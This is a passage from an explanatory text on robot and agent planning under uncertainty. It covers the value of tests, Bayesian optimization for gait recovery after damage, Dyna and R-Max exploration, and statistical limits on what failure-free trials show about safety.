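| Chance that the door is open | Best expected result without a test | Expected result with a free test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 | 6.2 | 0.2 |
| 30% | 6 | 7.2 | 1.2 |
| 60% | 6 | 8.4 | 2.4 |
| 90% | 9 | 9.6 | 0.6 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The bottom row applies if the planner treats its model as certain. The model predicts an open door, so the planner calculates that a test is worth nothing. To assign a test any value, the planner needs a probability that the model is wrong, for example from a record of how often similar predictions have failed.

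An unreliable test is worth less. If a sensor is right about the lock 60% of the time, its reading is worth 0.48 when the chance of an open door is 60%. When the chance is 90%, the reading is worth nothing, because the robot should take the door whatever the sensor shows. A perfect test of the colour of a passing trolley is also worthless, since no colour would change the route.

A test is worth more if the robot can reuse the result. If the door has a 5% chance of being open, a test that costs 1 is not worth running for a single delivery. Over 100 deliveries, the same test is worth 20, as long as nobody changes the lock.

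### Bayesian optimization

With thousands of candidate plans, working out the value of every possible series of tests is impractical. *Bayesian optimization* uses a simpler rule to pick one real test at a time. It keeps a predicted value and a standard deviation for every candidate, usually in a Gaussian process. This is a statistical model in which similar candidates have correlated values.

1. Score every candidate with a rule that favours high predictions and high uncertainty.
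2. Run the candidate with the highest score on the real system.
3. Update its prediction with the measured result, and adjust the predictions for similar candidates.
4. Repeat until a measured result is good enough or the budget runs out.

One common rule is *expected improvement*, the average gain over the best result so far, counting worse results as no gain. If the robot already knows that the detour earns 6, a door with a 60% chance of being open has an expected improvement of 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, the same as the value of the free test.

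Another rule adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the prediction. *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (Kim, 2026) compares ways for a simulated six-legged robot to recover from damage, one of which adds 1.5 standard deviations. A pessimistic planner subtracts its uncertainty instead, which makes sense when choosing a plan to rely on. Adding it makes sense when choosing a plan to try, because even a failed trial corrects the model.

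Suppose a damaged robot has three candidate gaits with predicted speeds in metres per second, each with a standard deviation of 0.10. It tries gait A, which has the highest score, and measures a speed of only 0.10. For the other gaits,

new prediction = old prediction + correlation with A × (A's measured speed − A's predicted speed),

and the standard deviation shrinks by a factor of √(1 − correlation²). (This assumes that the measurement is exact.)

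| Gait | Predicted speed | Score | Correlation with A | Prediction after testing A | Score after testing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.45 | – | 0.10 (measured) | – |
| B | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| C | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

The robot tries C next. B looked almost as good as A before the test, but it is so similar to A that A's failure makes B a poor candidate too.

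### A damaged robot that tests its gaits

*Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014; published in *Nature* in 2015) describes the best-known use of this method. Before deployment, a program simulated millions of gaits for a six-legged robot with 18 motors. It sorted them by how much of the time each leg touched the ground and kept the fastest gait of each kind, about 13,000 in total. The robot treated all the predicted speeds as uncertain, because nobody had tried the gaits on the physical robot.

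The researchers then damaged the real robot in four ways: shortening a leg, cutting power to a leg, removing one leg, and removing two. The robot received no description of the damage. It used Bayesian optimization to choose gaits, measured the speed of each, and stopped when one reached at least 90% of the best speed still predicted for any gait.

The median recovery took 8 trials and 66 seconds. The new gaits reached median speeds of 0.17 to 0.24 metres per second on the damaged robot, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 for a standard hand-designed gait. The simulator's predictions assumed an intact body, so many were far too high for the damaged robot. When the robot lost a leg, the early trials lowered the predictions for large groups of gaits, and the fast gaits that remained included those that used the missing leg least. The robot needed the precomputed gaits, because Bayesian optimization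 over the 36 numbers that define a gait found no working gait without them.

Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025), in *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, replaced the simulator with a learned world model. A real four-legged robot collected five hours of data, and a policy learned many gaits from imagined rollouts. After the robot was damaged, Bayesian optimization chose which gaits to try. For three of five kinds of real damage, this worked better than a policy that had learned only one gait. Each result comes from only two runs, so the evidence is much weaker than that of Cully and colleagues, who ran the recovery process 40 times for each kind of damage. Grillotti and colleagues also note that some of the learned gaits rely on the same legs, so one injury can spoil many of them.

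Optimistic testing is not always the best choice. Kim's robot cannot return to a standard starting position between trials, so a bad trial leaves it in a worse state for the next one. Kim's method therefore subtracts between 0.35 and 0.5 standard deviations from its predictions when it picks a gait to try. Over 108 simulated tasks, it ended with very poor gaits 28 percentage points less often than the method that adds 1.5 standard deviations. The two methods also differ in other ways. For example, the predictions of Kim's method account for the damage. In a more direct comparison on 27 development tasks, removing only the subtraction lowered the quality of the final gait by an average of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

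### Plans that the model underrates

If the simulator underrated a fast gait, the robot in the experiment by Cully and colleagues might settle for a slower one and stop searching before it tried the fast one. The program may also have discarded the fast gait before deployment, because it kept only the gait with the best simulated speed in each group.

Any planner that runs only the plans it rates highest can miss a better plan that its model underrates. Suppose the delivery robot's model predicts 10 for the locked door, 6 for the detour and 3 for a route through a courtyard, which would actually earn 9. The robot tries the door, earns nothing and corrects its model. It then takes the detour and earns 6, as predicted. Nothing in its experience contradicts the model any more, so it never tries the courtyard. The robot earned 6 less than the detour would have given it on the one trip when it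 tried the door. Because it underrates the courtyard, it earns 3 less than it could on every later trip.

Even a planner that treats its prediction about the courtyard as uncertain will not go there if it plans one delivery at a time. Suppose it gives the courtyard a 10% chance of earning 9 and a 90% chance of earning 3. The route is then worth 3.6 on average, 2.4 less than the detour. But if the courtyard turns out to earn 9, every later delivery gains 3. Since the chance of this is 10%, the expected gain is 0.3 per later delivery. Trying the courtyard once therefore raises the expected total if the robot has more than eight further deliveries.

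Two experiments with maze agents show the difference between overrating and underrating a path. The agents use Dyna, an architecture that Richard Sutton introduced around 1990. A Dyna agent records what each action did in each square. After every real step, it uses this record to take imagined steps and improve its estimates of which actions are best. In a simple maze, an agent without imagined steps needed about 25 trips to the goal to learn a nearly optimal route, while one that took 50 imagined steps per real step needed about three.

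In the *blocking maze*, the agent first learns a short path around the right side of a barrier. After 1,000 steps, the experimenters block this path and open a longer one on the left. The agent's model now overestimates the value of the old path. The agent keeps trying that path, fails to get through, and finds the new one after a period without reward.

In the *shortcut maze*, the agent learned a path around the left side. After 3,000 steps, a shorter path opened on the right and the old one stayed open. The agent never switched to the shortcut. Its model still had a wall there, so more planning made it less likely to explore that side.

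Occasional random moves do not help much. Suppose an agent moves randomly on one step in ten, choosing among four directions. It then takes any particular step against its plan 2.5% of the time. If it needs five such steps in a row to reach the shortcut, each attempt has about a 1 in 100 million chance of succeeding.

### Rewarding untested actions

An agent called Dyna-Q+ does find the shortcut. When it plans, it replaces the reward r that its model predicts for an action with

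r + κ√τ,

where τ is the number of time steps since the agent last tried that action in that square, and κ is a small constant. With κ at 0.001, the bonus is 0.01 after 100 steps and 0.1 after 10,000. The goal in this maze is worth 1, so the bonus starts small and eventually becomes large enough to change the route.

The bonus applies to imagined steps, so the agent can plan a long trip to test something at the end of it. That is why it succeeds where random moves fail. The agent also wastes some time repeatedly testing walls that never move.

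Brafman and Tennenholtz's (2002) R-Max algorithm turns the same idea into a guarantee. Without an opponent, it works as follows.

1. Mark every action in every state as unknown. In the model, an unknown action leads to an imaginary state that pays the highest possible reward forever.
2. Compute the best plan in this model and execute it.
3. Once the agent has tried an action in a state often enough, mark it as known and replace the optimistic assumption with the observed results.
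4. Compute a new plan and continue.

If the plan is likely to reach an unknown action, the agent learns something. Otherwise, the plan depends almost entirely on known actions, so its predicted value is nearly right. No other plan can be much better, because the model overestimates the value of everything still unknown. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that the agent gets close to the best achievable average reward in a number of steps polynomial in the size of the problem.

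MOReL, the offline method described earlier, penalises unknown actions instead, because its fixed recordings cannot correct an optimistic guess. R-Max can act, and its optimism means that its errors about unknown actions are overestimates, which it can correct by trying those actions, as in the blocking maze.

The proof of R-Max's guarantee requires the agent to try each action at least (4NTR/ε)³ times before calling it known, where N is the number of states, T the planning horizon, R the highest reward and ε the allowed error. With ten states, a horizon of 10, a highest reward of 1 and an allowed error of 0.1, that is 64 billion tries per action. A program can use far fewer tries in practice, but it then loses the guarantee. R-Max must also recognise states it has visited before, but a robot's camera almost never records exactly the same image twice.

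### What a clean record shows

Suppose engineers search the delivery robot's model for a plan that ends in the stairwell and find none. Unless the search was exhaustive, it may have missed one. Even an exhaustive search covers only the model, which may have the stairwell in the wrong place, so a plan that looks safe could still end with a fall.

Real trials without a failure are better evidence, and statistics gives a limit on what they show. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

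p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | Exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

After 300 clean trials, the engineers can rule out failure rates above about 1%, since a worse system would pass all 300 less than 5% of the time. A robot that makes 1,000 deliveries a day could still fail on ten of them. The engineers would need three million clean trials to lower the bound to one in a million.

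The trials must be independent. Kim's 108 tasks, for example, come from 36 physical conditions with three variations of each. If a robot passed all 108, the formula would give a bound of about 3%. But if the variations of a condition always succeeded or failed together, there would be only 36 independent trials, and the bound would be about 8%. *Nine Trials to Recover* (2026), a benchmark for damaged soft robots, deals with this by testing each body with two kinds of damage and counting only the worse result. It also set aside 75 new bodies before anyone had seen a result on them, so nobody could adjust a method until it passed those trials.

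The trials must also come from the same distribution as the plans the robot will run later. Switching to a stronger planner breaks this condition even if the model, the building and the tasks stay the same. For example, if one candidate plan in 1,000 goes through a wall where the model wrongly shows a hole, and such a plan always gets the highest score, a planner that compares more candidates will choose one more often.

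| Candidates compared per task | Share of tasks on which the planner picks a plan through the hole |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 9,000 | 99.99% |

A planner that compares three candidates has a 41% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. The resulting 1% upper bound on the failure rate is correct for that planner. If the engineers then switch to a search with 9,000 independent candidates, the robot will fail on almost every task. Similarly, a longer search with the same model failed more often on Wall.

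After such an upgrade, the engineers have to start counting again with plans from the new planner. They also have to start again after retraining the model, since the planner may then choose different plans. The old trials are still useful as training data and for checking that the new model predicts their results correctly.

### Plans that nobody can try

All of these methods assume that the agent can recover from a failed trial. Brafman and Tennenholtz point out that an agent can learn the best action in a state only if it can visit that state often enough to compare the alternatives. Their results are mainly useful in environments where the agent can reach every state from every other. R-Max would send a robot down a stairwell to learn the result, even though the robot might not be able to get back up.

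Other plans are too slow to test in full. If a building maintenance plan takes 20 years to show results, a complete trial would end too late to help with the decision. Engineers can still get some ground truth about such plans without a full trial.

The engineers can list the predictions a plan relies on and test each one separately. For a delivery, they might push the door, measure the floor's grip and weigh the parcel. These tests usually take little effort, and the engineers can use the calculation at the start of this section to decide which are worth running.

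Testing the parts of a plan separately does not show how they work together. Suppose the door stays open for 20 seconds after a push. In separate tests, the robot gets through in 15 seconds without a parcel and carries a heavy parcel along a corridor. But with the parcel it needs 25 seconds to get through, so the door closes on it. A plan with ten parts has 45 pairs and 120 groups of three that might interact in this way. Even without any interactions, if each of the ten parts fails 1% of the time, as many as one trip in ten can fail.

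The robot can take small, reversible steps by executing the beginning of a plan, comparing the result with the prediction, and turning back if they differ. This tests each part of the plan in the state that the earlier parts leave behind, so it reveals some interactions that separate tests miss. For a 20-year plan, the engineers can check the predictions for the first year.

However, a gait that works briefly can deteriorate, so Kim recorded simulated gaits over twelve segments of 0.75 seconds and a final three seconds. Later behaviour was also harder to predict. The correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.83 for quality in the first four segments, 0.65 for quality in the final three seconds, and only 0.38 for a measure of whether quality held up over the twelve segments.

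Safe Bayesian optimization chooses such steps systematically. It starts from a setting known to be safe and tries a new one only if even a pessimistic prediction stays within the safety limit. Each result makes the predictions for neighbouring settings more certain, so the region the robot may explore can grow. The safety guarantee depends on assumptions about how fast the outcome can change between neighbouring settings. A robot that moves towards a stairwell one centimetre at a time is stable until its wheels pass the edge, so a model that predicts gradual changes could classify the step over the edge as safe. Reversible steps also cannot test what happens after the first irreversible one.

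Engineers can also test the model on historical cases, since someone may already have run a similar plan, perhaps with another robot or in another building. They give the model the starting conditions of those cases and compare its predictions with what happened. This risks no new accidents, and it can cover complete plans, including ones that ended in disasters nobody would cause on purpose. The cases count as new evidence only if the model did not train on them.

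Historical cases don't show whether the present situation is similar enough to them. A record of robots crossing a ramp may omit the fact that all of them had rubber wheels. The record also contains only plans that people were willing to try, and a planner is most useful when it finds something new. For example, past human games contained little evidence about AlphaGo's 37th move. Historical cases may confirm every part of an original plan without including one in which the parts occurred together.

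Gathering enough evidence to justify a dangerous plan can therefore be impractical. Suppose a shortcut past the stairwell earns a reward of 10 and the detour earns 6, but a fall destroys a robot and reduces the reward by 1,000. The shortcut is worth taking only if the chance of a fall is below about 0.4%. To establish this from complete trials alone, the engineers would need about 750 trials without a fall. If the true rate were exactly 0.4%, running 750 trials would destroy three robots on average.
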